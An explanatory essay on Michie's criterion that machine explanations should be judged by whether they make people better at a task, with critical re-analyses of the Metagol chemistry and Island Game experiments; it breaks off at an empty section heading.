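# Judging machine explanations by whether they make people better at the task

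## The standard and how it is measured

Most AI systems today learn their behaviour from data, and their builders often cannot tell why a system gave one answer rather than another. Interpretability researchers try to provide explanations, such as a list of rules the system has learned, a highlighted region of an X-ray, a ranking of the factors that counted most towards a decision, or a paragraph of text. They disagree about how to tell a good explanation from a bad one. One standard, older than most of the field, is solely whether people who receive an explanation then predict or decide more accurately than comparable people who do not.

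Nobody's opinion of the explanation counts toward this standard. An explanation that is correct and that readers enjoy still fails if their scores don't improve. The standard comes from Donald Michie, a British pioneer of AI who by 1988 was Chief Scientist of the Turing Institute in Glasgow. He came to it largely through chess.

### The human window

At a computing conference in Toronto in 1977, Kenneth Thompson of Bell Laboratories presented a program that played the chess ending of king and queen against king and rook. Thompson had computed the best move in each of about four million positions and stored the results in a table. With correct play, the side with the queen wins from nearly all of these positions. Michie and Johnston (1984) report in *The Creative Computer* that two International Masters, Hans Berliner and Lawrence Day, took the queen against the program and repeatedly failed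 to win, although every position they faced was winning. The program kept moving its rook away from its king, which chess players learn never to do. Berliner and Day wanted to know the idea behind this defence, but the only explanation available was that the moves were in the table.

At the opposite extreme, a program that stores almost nothing and searches ahead through every continuation can be just as opaque. It can print its whole analysis on request, but the printout might run to a hundred million positions. Michie called the narrow region between these extremes the "human window", where a program's memory and its amount of calculation are both on a human scale. Michie and Johnston put that scale at about seven items in short-term memory and some twenty elementary discriminations a second.

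Michie set out the idea in a 1982 article on rule-based learning, and van Emden and Vellino restate it as two conditions in *From Chinese Room to Human Window*. A person must be able to understand the program's method and to carry it out. Anyone can understand the rules of chess plus exhaustive search, but no one has enough memory to carry out the search. Thompson's table meets only the second condition, because anyone could look up the right move if it were printed like a telephone directory, but they wouldn't learn why the move is good. Rules that pair a recognisable class of positions with a sub-goal can satisfy both conditions.

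Michie thought of this as a safety matter. The industrial example was a Dutch steel mill where output fell after the firm Hoogovens automated it in the 1970s. The operators did not understand the control programs, left them to run, and intervened too late when something went wrong. Michie and Johnston concluded that designers should give up some machine performance for transparency. The mill is fairly weak evidence for that, because the new design also enclosed the steel strip, and the operators could no longer see what they were controlling.

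### Weak, strong and ultra-strong learning

The human window describes a class of programs but provides no procedure for finding out whether a given program belongs to it. Work in Michie's own circle suggested that a readable format was not enough to show that a program did. *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement* (Michie and Hayes-Michie, 1988), a report for the US Army, reprints a paper in which Stephen Muggleton discusses earlier decision trees for chess endings. (A decision tree is a branching series of questions that ends in a verdict.) A learning program by the computer scientist Ross Quinlan had produced the trees from examples. They were provably correct and ran up to a hundred times faster than the usual algorithms, but chess experts could not understand them.

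Michie and Hayes-Michie's aims include machine methods for teaching such concepts to experts, in endings too complex for any expert to master alone. They also describe an early attempt to measure something similar. John Roycroft, a leading endgame specialist, attempted the ending of two bishops against knight, first after studying it without Thompson's database and then after unlimited access to the database. He achieved only partial mastery. Because he was the only subject and nobody studied for the same number of hours without the database, one cannot tell how much the database contributed.

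In the same year Michie published three criteria for machine learning, which take in what a program does for people as well as what it predicts. Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, report them as follows:

- A *weak* learner predicts better as it receives more data.
- A *strong* learner also states what it has learned in explicit symbolic form.
- An *ultra-strong* learner also teaches what it has learned to a person, who then performs better than a person who studied the training data alone.

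Quinlan's trees were strong but, judging by the experts' reaction, far from ultra-strong. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and reinforcement learning, puts AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, at the weak level, along with most modern machine learning.

The field as a whole took up neither of the higher criteria. According to Muggleton and colleagues, this was because researchers could easily score predictive accuracy but had no agreed way to score comprehensibility, so the definitions of the 1990s included only accuracy. The best-known is Tom Mitchell's, which Riddle (1998) gives in university course notes: a program learns from experience if its performance at some class of tasks, by some measure, improves with that experience. The definition does not require anyone to understand what the program has learned, so a statistical model that nobody can read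 satisfies it as well as a page of rules does. Muggleton and colleagues work on symbolic learners and plainly regret the change. Another reason for it was presumably that statistical models often predicted better. Symbolic methods survived in inductive logic programming, a branch of machine learning whose programs output explicit logical rules that fit the examples and some given background knowledge. Even there, Muggleton and colleagues knew of no documented attempt to apply Michie's third criterion before their own, thirty years after Michie stated it.

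### What "better at the task" can mean

Before running a trial, Muggleton's group had to define comprehension in a way they could score. They modelled it on school reading tests, in which a child reads a passage and answers questions about it, some requiring inference. In their version the passage is a short logic program. One example defines a relation, p, using another, p1, which holds between a parent and a child. Readers are told that John is Mary's father and Mary is Harry's mother, and are asked whether p holds between John and Harry. It does, and a reader who notices that p means "grandparent" hardly needs to work it out. A program's comprehensibility is the average accuracy with which people classify new cases "after brief study and without further sight" of it.

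*Unaided performance* is how well people do the task once the explanation has been taken away, and measuring it shows whether they have learned anything. A medical student needs this kind of improvement, and so does a scientist who wants to apply a machine's discovery to a new problem. But aided and unaided performance are easy to confuse. When Muggleton and colleagues go on to define learning with a machine's help, they drop the requirement that people work without further sight of the machine's rules. People who can still see the rules may get every case right by applying them line by line, which shows only that they can follow instructions.

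Much of the later research measures an *assisted decision* instead, in which a person decides while seeing the AI's answer and perhaps its explanation. In a typical case, a radiologist reads a scan with a suggested diagnosis on the screen. This measures how accurate the person and the machine are together. The person can score well without learning anything, simply by agreeing with an accurate machine. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, distinguishes *augmentation*, where people with AI help outperform people alone, from *synergy*, where they outperform both people alone and the AI alone. A hospital could have substantial augmentation and still get better diagnoses from the AI alone.

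In other experiments, people try to predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. Researchers call people's accuracy at this *simulatability* and use it to test whether they understand the model. Suppose a bank's model refuses every applicant under 25. Someone who has learned this will correctly predict a refusal for a 23-year-old, even if that applicant would have repaid the loan. This knowledge is useful to an auditor looking for unfair refusals, but it does little for a loan officer who has to judge who will repay. A gain in simulatability is therefore no evidence that the officer's judgement has improved.

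### The explanatory effect and the choice of control

Whichever of these scores the researchers choose, the quantity they are after is a difference:

*explanatory effect = mean score of people given the explanation − mean score of comparable people without it*

A positive effect is beneficial and a negative one harmful. In the notation of Muggleton and colleagues, Michie's criterion comes out as

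C(S, M(E)) − C(S, E) > 0

where S is a group of people, E the set of examples, M(E) the program that a machine learned from those examples, and C the mean accuracy on new cases. (Muggleton and colleagues write their own hypothesis with "greater than or equal to", which would let through an explanation that changed nothing. Michie's wording requires an actual increase.) The harmful case does occur. Lun Ai (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, found effects of both signs in simple two-person games, and tied the sign to a "cognitive window", a conjectured range of rule complexity within which a learned rule can help a person.

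Experimenters randomly assign people to the two groups to make them comparable. They must also choose what the group without the explanation receives, and this choice can reverse the result. In an invented example, people judge from inspection reports whether a used car will need a major repair within a year. People working alone are right 60% of the time, those who also see an AI's answer are right 75% of the time, and those who see the answer with an explanation of it are right 72% of the time.

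People who see the AI's answer with an explanation score 12 points higher than people working alone, but 3 points lower than people who see only the answer. The 12-point gain is the combined effect of the answer, which adds 15 points, and the explanation, which takes away 3. A dealer deciding whether to install the system might reasonably look at the 12-point gain, but the designer deciding whether to show the explanation should look at the 3-point loss, because only that comparison isolates the explanation's effect. If the AI alone is right 80% of the time, people using the system do better than people alone (augmentation) but don't do better than both people alone and the AI alone (synergy).

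An explanation could lower people's accuracy by three points if it made them more likely to agree with the AI, whether the AI was right or wrong. In another invented example, the AI is right on 80 of 100 cars. People who see only its answer accept 67 of the 80 right answers and catch 8 of the 20 errors, so they are right on 75 cars. People who also read the explanation accept 70 of the right answers but catch only 2 of the errors, so they are right on 72. Accepting an AI's wrong answer is called *overreliance*, and here it rises from 12 of the 20 errors to 18.

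Researchers commonly use four comparison groups:

| What the comparison group receives | What the comparison rules out |
|---|---|
| No help | That people could already do the task this well |
| The examples, with no explanation (*self-learning*) | That studying the data did the teaching |
| The AI's answer alone | That the gain came from the answer |
| The AI's answer with a meaningless explanation | That any text of similar length, or the extra time spent reading, would have had the same effect |

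Self-learning is the control in Michie's own criterion and suits tests of unaided performance. For assisted decisions, the answer-only group matters most, and a trial without it provides very little evidence about explanations. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025), which despite its title is a separate paper from that of Muggleton and colleagues, compares self-learning with explanations from a language-model pipeline and adds a group who read concise explanations by human experts. This group serves as a benchmark, because if the experts' explanations do not raise scores either, the problem may be the task or the time allowed.

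Small effects also take many people to detect. If individual scores in the car example have a standard deviation of 12 points, fewer than twenty people per group are enough for an 80% chance of detecting a 12-point effect at the usual 5% significance level. A 3-point effect requires about 250 per group. With forty people per group, researchers could easily establish that the package helps and report "no significant effect" of the explanation when the explanation was doing slight harm.

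### Other tests of an explanation

*Towards a Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, a 2017 paper by Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim, introduced the usual classification of evaluation methods. In application-grounded evaluation, the most demanding kind, real users do their real task, such as doctors making diagnoses, and researchers score the outcome. Human-grounded evaluation also tests people, but on a simpler task, so that researchers can recruit members of the public. Most tests of simulatability are of this kind. Functionally grounded evaluation involves no people. Researchers compute a proxy, such as the depth of a decision tree, and treat a better value as a sign of a better explanation.

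Michie's standard applies only to the levels of evaluation that involve people, which excludes proxies such as the length of a decision tree. A short tree is probably easier to follow than a long one, but that has to be tested, and Doshi-Velez and Kim recommended proxies mainly for kinds of model already validated in experiments with people. Simplified tasks do involve people, but a gain among paid volunteers on a toy problem may not carry over to specialists at work.

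The most common alternative is to ask users how clear an explanation is, or how much they trust the system after reading it. These ratings are easy to collect, and they matter to anyone selling a product, but they measure how people receive an explanation and don't show what they can do with it. An even easier method replaces the people with an *LLM judge*, a language model that scores the explanations. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* reports a systematic gap between such scores and what people learned.

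Other researchers score *faithfulness*, meaning how accurately an explanation describes what the model computed. Faithfulness is different from usefulness, as Michie's circle had found by 1988. Michie and Hayes-Michie arranged for thirteen chess masters and endgame analysts to receive a computer's 71-move win with queen against two bishops and a request to describe its main features. One of the three who replied doubted that the phases people see in such play are real, and added, "To teach, we shall devise patterns, real or imaginary." An imaginary pattern that helped people win the ending would pass Michie's test but fail any test of faithfulness.

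Ross King led the work on Adam, a robotic system that formed hypotheses about yeast genes and tested them in the laboratory. In his 2026 survey of machines that automate science, he says evaluators should test whether scientists can use a machine's discovery to make correct predictions, design experiments or solve problems that were beyond them before, and he cites Michie's ultra-strong criterion as the model. For the Nobel Turing Challenge, which aims for AI systems capable of Nobel-quality discoveries by 2050, he asks for a controlled study of human performance as evidence of explanation. He also requires explanations to be faithful to the evidence and reasoning behind a result, because language models can write persuasive accounts that misstate the basis of their conclusions.

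King was applying inductive logic programming to drug design in the early 1990s, so this support comes from within the tradition that kept Michie's criterion alive and doesn't show that the wider field has accepted it. King also notes that an explanation that suits a mathematician may be useless to an experimental biologist, and recommends testing each kind of explanation on appropriate users. The formula already allows for this, since the S in C(S, M(E)) stands for a particular group of people, and the same explanation can have a positive effect in one group and a negative effect in another.

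## Reaction rules in an invented chemistry: the first experiment to meet the standard

In December 2016 Muggleton and colleagues gave students a rule that a program had learned about an invented chemistry. Students who saw the rule classified new pairs of substances far more accurately than students who had only the data, which is what Michie's ultra-strong criterion requires. But the rule was very close to being the answer to the test, which limits what we can conclude from the result.

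### How to read a learned rule

The program wrote its rules in Prolog, a logic programming language. A Prolog rule for one kind of grandparent looks like this:

`grandparent(X,Y) :- father(X,Z), mother(Z,Y).`

The sign `:-` means "if", the comma between the two conditions means "and", and the capital letters stand for any person. So X is a grandparent of Y if X is the father of some Z who is Y's mother. Words like `father` and `grandparent` are *predicates*, names for a property or a relation. This rule covers only a mother's father, and a full definition needs four rules, one for each combination of father and mother.

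A learning program can shorten the definition by first making up a relation of its own:

| Rule | Reading |
|---|---|
| `grandparent(X,Y) :- inv(X,Z), inv(Z,Y).` | X is a grandparent of Y if `inv` holds between X and some Z, and between that Z and Y |
| `inv(X,Y) :- father(X,Y).` | `inv` holds between X and Y if X is Y's father |
| `inv(X,Y) :- mother(X,Y).` | `inv` also holds if X is Y's mother |

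Here `inv` is an *invented predicate*, one that appears in what the program learned but not in its background knowledge. A person soon sees that it means "parent", but the program has no word for it and uses a placeholder. Gentili, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Predicate Renaming via Large Language Models*, used seven language models to suggest such missing names, and six produced "parent" for this one. With a real set of rules about ring structures in molecules, Gentili and colleagues found it hard to tell whether the suggestions meant anything and thought a domain expert should decide. Fourteen people scored the names for the simpler rules, but a high score does not show that the name helps anyone apply the rule.

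### Family relations under strange names

Schmid, Zeller and colleagues had already run an experiment closer to that question in *How does Predicate Invention affect Human Comprehensibility?* (2017), and the 2018 paper includes it as its first experiment. The participants were cognitive science students at the University of Osnabrück who had taken at least one Prolog course. Of the 87 who started, three did not finish and the researchers dropped six for answering "don't know" to over half the questions, which left 78.

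Each student studied definitions of four relations (grandfather, grandparent, great-grandparent and ancestor), all under the meaningless name `p`, and answered seven questions about each. Five questions named two people and asked whether `p` held between them. The other two named one person and asked who could fill the other place. A definition's average score estimates how comprehensible it is. Students also had to propose a proper name for `p`.

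Those who found the right name scored higher on all four relations:

| Relation | Students who named it correctly | Their mean score (of 7) | Mean score of students who gave a wrong name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 28 | 6.68 | 5.15 |
| Grandparent | 50 | 6.56 | 5.04 |
| Great-grandparent | 54 | 6.76 | 5.78 |
| Ancestor | 32 | 5.75 | 3.08 |

Stronger students would probably do better both at recognising the concept and at answering the questions, so a link between the two doesn't show that recognition makes the questions easier. The experiment allows a partial check, because some students had to propose a name before answering and others afterwards. Naming first brought no general benefit, which surprised the researchers. This is some evidence against the idea that naming the concept helps students answer, though asking students for a name doesn't ensure that they find the right one.

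Half the students saw the words "father" and "mother" and everyday first names, while the other half saw the codes `q1` and `q2` and names like `ab`. The students who saw ordinary words scored higher on average on every relation, but the difference was clearly significant only for grandfather, where it was about one and a half points.

Invented predicates helped even less reliably. Every student saw two of the four definitions with an invented predicate for "parent" and two without. Schmid and colleagues expected the predicate to help where it shortened the definition, measured by the number of predicate and variable symbols. It cuts the great-grandparent definition from 96 symbols to 24 and the grandparent definition from 36 to 21, but lengthens the grandfather definition from 18 to 21. The only sign of the expected benefit was on great-grandparent, among students who saw coded names and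 answered the questions before proposing a name. They scored about 1.6 points higher with the invented predicate, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09).

The results also depended on the readers. In a pilot at Imperial College London, 13 of 16 computer science students who knew Prolog well answered every question correctly, and neither the codes nor the invented predicates made a difference. About a third of the students made notes on the question sheets, and some wrote in the family words before they started answering.

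### The chemistry task

Everyone in these tests already knew what a grandparent was, so the experiment could not show that a machine had taught them anything. For the second experiment, Muggleton and colleagues disguised the same family tree as chemistry. "Father" became a reaction called q1, "mother" became one called q2, and the relatives became substances with two-letter names.

The participants were 43 cognitive science undergraduates at Osnabrück, again with a good background in Prolog and logic. They had to imagine working in a laboratory that had made 21 observations, in which an arrow leads from a starting substance to a product:

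- **q1:** ab → ac, ae; ad → ag, ai; ae → aj, al; ag → an, ao; aj → ap, aq
- **q2:** aa → ac, ae; ac → ag, ai; af → aj, al, am; ah → an, ao; ak → ap, aq

The laboratory had also tested ten pairs of substances to see whether getting from the first to the second was *exothermic*, meaning that it releases energy as heat or light:

| Exothermic | Not exothermic |
|---|---|
| ac to an | aa to ab |
| aa to al | ad to ai |
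| ab to ag | ab to aq |
| ae to ap | aj to ap |
| aa to ag | an to ac |

The puzzle was to work out what the five pairs on the left have in common. Metagol, an inductive logic programming system, learned four rules from these examples:

| Metagol's rule | Reading |
|---|---|
| `exothermic(X,Y) :- q1(X,Z), q1(Z,Y).` | q1 turns X into some Z, and q1 turns Z into Y |
| `exothermic(X,Y) :- q1(X,Z), q2(Z,Y).` | q1 turns X into some Z, and q2 turns Z into Y |
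| `exothermic(X,Y) :- q2(X,Z), q2(Z,Y).` | q2 turns X into some Z, and q2 turns Z into Y |
| `exothermic(X,Y) :- q2(X,Z), q1(Z,Y).` | q2 turns X into some Z, and q1 turns Z into Y |

A pair is exothermic if any one of the four applies. Together they mean that two reactions in a row, no matter which two, lead from the first substance to the second. The negative results rule out the obvious alternatives. One step leads from ad to ai and three lead from ab to aq, while an and ac are two steps apart but in the wrong order.

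The pair ab and aj, which is not among the ten results, shows what the test required. Reaction q1 turns ab into ac or ae. The only products of ac are ag and ai, so that route fails, but q1 turns ae into aj. The first rule therefore applies, with ae as Z, and the pair is exothermic.

The researchers randomly divided the students into two groups. The 22 in the first group saw the observations and the test results, tried to write down the rule, and took a seven-question test that matched the family-tree one. They then saw Metagol's rules and took a second test of the same form. The 21 in the second group did an unrelated task of similar length and effort, then saw Metagol's rules and took only the second test. The session lasted about twenty minutes.

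### What the students found and scored

One of the 22 students wrote down the correct rules. Twelve others tried and failed, and nine wrote nothing. One failed attempt was identical to Metagol's fourth rule, which is correct but explains only two of the five exothermic pairs. Another student defined the pairs that are *not* exothermic and counted everything else as exothermic. That version gets eight of the ten results right, failing on the pair three steps apart and the pair in the wrong order.

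Muggleton and colleagues excluded the successful student, who had full marks on both tests, from the score analysis. The other 21 averaged 1.76 out of 7 before they saw Metagol's rules and 5.24 afterwards. The second group, which saw the rules immediately, averaged 4.33.

The main result, a rise from 1.76 to 5.24, compares the same people tested twice. By the second test they had spent longer with the observations and had already practised on seven similar questions, which may account for some of the rise. The second group had neither advantage and scored 0.9 points lower. Muggleton and colleagues treat the two groups' final scores as equal because the difference was not significant. But with about twenty students per group, they could easily have missed a real difference of that size. Detecting it reliably would take around ninety per group.

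A better estimate comes from comparing the first group before it saw the rules with the second group after it saw them. Students were assigned to the groups at random, and both groups were taking the test for the first time. Michie's criterion also requires this comparison. The difference is 2.6 points, or 2.3 if the successful student is put back in the first group, as a randomised comparison requires. A standard t-test on the published means and standard deviations gives p of about 0.002 for the smaller figure, so the effect remains, at about two thirds of its headline size.

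The starting score was also low. Someone who guessed at every question would average 3.0, since they would get half of the five true-or-false questions right and a quarter of the two questions with four possible answers. The unaided students scored considerably lower, presumably because many of them chose "don't know", which scored nothing. The researchers excluded students who did this too often from the family-tree experiment, but they report no such exclusion here. So part of the gain probably comes from students being more willing to answer. The second group scored only 1.3 points more than a guesser would.

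### Whether the students learned the rule

Muggleton and colleagues call the result a world-first demonstration of ultra-strong machine learning, and King still cites it as the first in 2026. In the slides for a 2024 lecture called *Comprehensibility*, Muggleton summarizes the result as showing that machines can teach humans unfamiliar concepts.

The word "teach" suggests that the students could manage without the rules afterwards, and it isn't clear that anyone checked. The group's definition of comprehensibility doesn't allow people to see the program again, but in the family-tree experiment the page with the first question displayed it. The chemistry test used the same survey software and form of questions, and the 2018 paper does not mention taking the rules away during the test. The 21 observations must have stayed available in some form, since nobody could be expected to memorise them.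 If the rules stayed too, the students may only have been following instructions, which is still useful in a laboratory, where a chemist can keep a rule pinned to the wall. A short test some days later, with the observations but without the rules, would have shown whether the students had learned them.

The instructions were also in Prolog, a language these students had studied. The four rules might have had no effect on someone who had never seen it. Ai later widened the group's definition so that people study an explanation based on the learned program, which need not be the program itself. This made it possible to test explanations in ordinary language and pictures, some of which lowered scores.

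### The rule as the answer

Even if the students did learn the rule, one can object to calling it an explanation, because the test asked which pairs are exothermic and Metagol's rules define which pairs are. Anyone who can read the rules and look up the observations can get full marks. The gain shows that a machine-learned rule can be communicated to people, but not that Metagol's version communicates it particularly well. The experiment had no comparison group that read the same rule in a person's words, such as "two reactions in a row lead from the first substance to the second". Such a group might well have scored above 5.24, because a reader of the four Prolog rules has to notice their common pattern or else check each rule in turn.

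Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, make a related distinction between whether a person can apply a model, whether it fits what the person already knows, and whether it serves the person's purpose. They place the measure used by Muggleton and colleagues mainly under the first, although they allow that the naming questions touch on the second. Their example of the difference is a model in which the temperature rises on odd-numbered days and falls on even-numbered ones. The model makes no sense, but anyone can apply it without a mistake, so it would score as highly comprehensible on a test of how accurately people apply it.

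This problem could not arise in the chemistry experiment, because the researchers had invented the chemistry and Metagol had recovered its rule exactly. Anyone who correctly predicted what the rule implied also got the right answer. A rule learned from real data is usually only roughly right, so a person who follows it faithfully will get wrong answers where the rule is wrong. Muggleton and colleagues acknowledge that their hypothesis holds only where the machine learning itself is effective.

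Muggleton and colleagues would respond to the charge of handing over the answer by saying, more or less, that this is what teaching is. Michie did not require that a human teacher be unable to do the same job. The students were trained in logic and had all the evidence Metagol had, yet only one found the rule, while most of those who saw it could use it at least moderately well. Muggleton and colleagues infer that some relational concepts are hard for people to find but easy to apply once stated. For such concepts, a machine that outputs a readable rule is valuable even if the rule is nothing more than the answer, because everyone who reads it can benefit from one successful search. They even argue that black-box learning is acceptable for building intelligent individuals but not intelligent societies that include people.

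One puzzle in one classroom is thin evidence that finding a rule is harder than applying it, though the asymmetry is plausible and mathematicians know it well from proofs. Nine of the 22 students never wrote down an attempt, so the failure rate partly reflects how hard they tried in a twenty-minute session. Applying the rule was not all that easy either, since the students who saw it at once still lost more than a third of the marks. The concept was "grandparent", which 50 of the 78 students in the earlier experiment had named correctly when they saw its definition, so it was not hard in general. It was hard to find here because students had to extract it from a list of coded facts. Presenting the same facts differently, for instance as a drawn tree, might have let many more students find it without Metagol.

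## The Island Game: a correct explanation that lowered scores

The chemistry experiment tested one rule, which helped. Ai and four colleagues, including Muggleton and Schmid, later tested three rules from a single learned program, for winning a simple board game in one, two or three moves. All three rules are correct. Crowdworkers who saw explanations of them got better at winning in two moves and apparently worse at winning in three. They took the final test without the explanations, so their scores measure unaided performance, which the chemistry scores may not.

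### Noughts and crosses in disguise

The Island Game is a disguised version of noughts and crosses, or tic-tac-toe. Two players take turns marking squares in a three-by-three grid, X goes first, and whoever fills a line of three squares wins. MIPlain, a system related to the Metagol system that learned the chemistry rule, had learned how to win as X.

The researchers began with three trials of the ordinary game, with undergraduates at Imperial College London, pupils at a German middle school, and crowdworkers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, who do small paid tasks online. Explanations had no consistent effect in any of the trials. Ai and colleagues thought that the adults knew the game too well to improve much, and that the pupils had limited attention and too much to take in. Both accounts are plausible, but the researchers arrived at them after seeing the results.

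They then needed an equally hard game that nobody had played. The Island Game has three islands with three territories each, and each territory carries the symbols of one or more resources, such as water or fish. A player wins by controlling either a whole island or three territories with the same resource. Each territory corresponds to a square of the grid. Three of the grid's eight winning lines become islands, and the other five become resources. Every threat and every win in one game has an exact counterpart in the other, but players no longer see the winning combinations as lines.

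Earlier psychological research gave the group reason to expect the disguise to work. People can usually reuse a solution when they recognise that a new problem matches an old one, but whether they recognise the match depends heavily on how alike the two problems look.

### What MIPlain learned

The rules are easier to follow on the ordinary grid. They rely on *pairs*. A pair is two marks by the same player in a line whose third square is empty, so it is a threat to win on the next turn.

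| To win in | MIPlain's rule in words |
|---|---|
| One move | Make a move that completes a line. |
| Two moves | Make a move that leaves you with exactly two pairs and your opponent with none. |
| Three moves | Make a move that gives you exactly one pair, where your opponent's block leaves a position that you can win in two moves. |

The two-move rule works because the opponent can block only one of the two pairs and cannot win first without a pair of their own. In the three-move rule, the player makes a single threat to force the opponent's reply, then applies the two-move rule to the resulting position.

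Suppose X holds the top-left corner, O holds the top-middle square, and it is X's turn. If X takes the centre, X has one pair, on the diagonal, and O has to block it in the bottom-right corner. X then takes the middle-left square, which makes one pair down the left side and another across the middle row. O has no pairs, so X wins next turn. If X takes the bottom-right corner first instead, X again has a pair on the diagonal, but O blocks it in the centre and makes a pair down the middle column. X has to block that pair, which makes only one new pair for X, and with correct play the game is a draw. Both first moves make exactly one pair, so X needs the rest of the rule to tell them apart.

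The researchers gave MIPlain the idea of a pair. Their earlier system, MIGO, learned to win the same game given only which moves are legal and which positions are won or drawn. MIGO's two-move rule amounts to finding a move after which the opponent can neither win immediately nor stop you from winning on your next turn. This rule is also correct, but using it means working through the opponent's replies in your head. Counting pairs on the board replaces most of this search.

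### The cognitive window

Ai links the cognitive window directly to Michie's human window, with its limits on memory and calculation. The cognitive window has one limit for learning a rule and another for applying it, and the published paper presents both as conjectures.

The limit on learning treats a learner as someone who searches through possible rules until one fits, and who can search only so many. For a learned program P and a group of people H, the bound on that search is

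*B(P, H) = mⁿ · p^((1+j)n)*

where

- *m* is the number of rule templates. A template is a pattern such as "P is true of a board if Q and R are", with blanks where the names of the predicates go.
- *p* is the number of predicates available to fill the blanks.
- *j* is the largest number of conditions a template can have.
- *n* is the largest number of clauses that everyone in the group can understand. A clause is one line of the program, a conclusion with its conditions.

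The formula counts the possible programs with *n* clauses. Each clause uses one of *m* templates. Each template has up to 1 + *j* blanks, one for the conclusion and *j* for the conditions, and there are *p* ways to fill each blank. That makes *m · p^(1+j)* possible clauses, and therefore *(m · p^(1+j))^n* possible programs.

MIPlain had four templates (*m* = 4) with at most two conditions each (*j* = 2). Ai and colleagues count two predicates (*p* = 2), one for making a move and one for counting pairs. This gives 4 × 2³ = 32 possible clauses.

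| Clauses | Possible programs | Where the number comes up |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32² = 1,024 | The two-move rule, and the estimated limit for crowdworkers |
| 4 | 32⁴ = 1,048,576 | The estimated limit for students |
| 7 | 32⁷ ≈ 34 billion | The three-move rule, which contains the two-move rule |

The conjecture is that a rule does harm if the number of possible programs of its size exceeds the limit *B*. The three-move rule is far over the limit for both groups, while the two-move rule is exactly at the limit for crowdworkers.

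Comparing 34 billion with 1,024 is less informative than it looks, because *m*, *p* and *j* are the same on both sides and only the number of clauses differs, seven against two. The formula would matter if someone compared rules built from different templates or predicates, but the Island Game experiment didn't do that. The formula also doesn't explain why the effect would be negative. If a rule is too long to learn, one might expect people to ignore it and do as well as before.

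The limit on applying a rule concerns mental work. A rule brings no benefit, according to the second conjecture, if applying it costs at least as much as solving the problem directly. To measure the cost, the researchers write out the steps that a computer would go through and count the symbols. An unknown costs 1, a board costs 10 (one for its name and one for each of nine squares), and a relation costs 1 plus the cost of whatever it relates. In their worked example X has to move, and the program must produce a legal next position:

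| Step | Count | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ask which position can follow this board | 1 for "move", 10 for the board, 1 for the unknown | 12 |
| Give an answer, the same board with one more X | 1 for "move", 10 for each of two boards | 21 |
| Stop, having found an answer | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | 34 |

"Solving the problem directly" means using the program that needs the fewest background ideas, which here is MIGO's. For one-move wins, MIPlain and MIGO have the same rule, so both take the same work to apply and the explanation should not help. For two-move and three-move wins, MIPlain's rules take less work because they count pairs instead of searching, as MIGO's do.

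Part of that saving arises because the count treats "number of pairs" as a single symbol and leaves out the work of finding the pairs, for which a player might have to check three islands and five resources. The game's display reduced this work by putting an island or resource in bold when Blue, the participant's colour, held two of its three places. Without the bold type, finding pairs in the disguised game might be quite tiring, but the count would stay the same.

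### The experiment

Each participant learned the rules, played one practice game against a computer that moved at random, and then tried to find the best move in each of 15 positions. Five positions were winnable in one move, five in two and five in three.

Training consisted of nine more positions, three of each kind, with two possible moves marked on each. Participants chose a move and then learned which was right. The self-learning group got nothing else. The explained group also saw pictures of how the game would continue after each move, with short comments based on MIPlain's rules. For a right move in a three-move win, the comments were that Blue obtains one pair, the opponent then prevents a triplet, and Blue next obtains two pairs while the opponent has none. The comment on the wrong move was "Not enough pair(s)". The researchers had translated the rules into English partly by hand,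 so the wording is not purely the machine's.

Everyone then answered another 15 questions, which were the original positions rotated or flipped. The researchers taught both groups what a pair is, so even the self-learners knew the main concept in MIPlain's strategy. This makes it a fairly demanding test of the explanations, because it measures only what they add to that knowledge.

Ninety crowdworkers, aged from 18 to over 65, took part. The main analysis covers 58 of them, 29 in each group, whose scores before training were within one standard deviation of the average. Ai and colleagues wanted to leave out people who were already too good to improve and people who were struggling with the interface.

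| Wins in | Prediction from the window | Result for the explained group | What the p-value compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| One move | No benefit | No better than self-learning | None given |
| Two moves | Benefit possible | Better than self-learning | The two groups after training (p = 0.028) |
| Three moves | Harm | Lower scores than before training | The explained group before and after training (p = 0.005) |

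The results fit the window. Ai and colleagues attribute each result to the condition that the rule meets or breaks, and they consider both conjectures confirmed.

### Which comparison shows harm

The two-move result uses the comparison that Michie's criterion requires. The groups scored about the same before training, and afterwards the group with explanations scored higher than the self-learners, who had none. The three-move result, as the paper words it, compares the explained group with itself. That group started level with the self-learners, and its score then fell. But the researchers define harm as doing worse than self-learners. Their abstract does describe performance as significantly worse than unaided learning, but the p-value of 0.005 doesn't establish that.

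The two comparisons can easily give different results. *Comparisons against baseline within randomised groups are often used* (Bland and Altman, 2011) discusses a trial of an "anti-ageing" cream in which wrinkles improved significantly in the group that used it (p = 0.013) but not in the group that used a placebo (p = 0.11). Newspapers reported that the cream worked, but the difference between the two groups was not significant. Bland and Altman then simulated trials with 30 people per group, almost the size of the Island Game groups, in which both treatments had the same effect. In 37% of the trials, one group changed significantly and the other did not.

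Tiredness, rather than the explanations, might have lowered scores in the Island Game. The second set of questions came towards the end of a session that could take an hour, and the three-move positions were the hardest. If so, the self-learners' scores may have fallen too.

A rough calculation shows how much the evidence for harm depends on the self-learners' scores. It assumes that the p-value of 0.005 comes from an ordinary two-sided paired test and that individual changes varied equally in both groups. If the self-learners' average did not change, comparing the groups directly would give a p-value of about 0.035. If their average fell by even a tenth as much as the explained group's, the difference would no longer be significant at the 5% level. The evidence still leans towards harm, but it is a good deal weaker than 0.005 suggests.

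A different sub-sample of 30 crowdworkers gives a small independent check. Half of them had explanations and half did not. After the test, each described in writing the strategy behind six of their own moves, and the researchers chose wrong or hesitant moves first. The reported accuracies translate into these numbers of errors among the chosen moves:

| Wins in | Errors, self-learning (15 people) | Errors, explained (15 people) |
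|---|---|---|
| One move | 12 | 12 |
| Two moves | 19 | 18 |
| Three moves | 14 | 15 |

Because the researchers picked wrong moves first, a large effect in either direction would probably have shown up here as a difference in errors. Each difference is in the predicted direction but amounts to a single answer. With fifteen people per group and at most six moves each, these results can't rule out a moderate effect, but they don't support a large one.

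### How good the evidence for the window is

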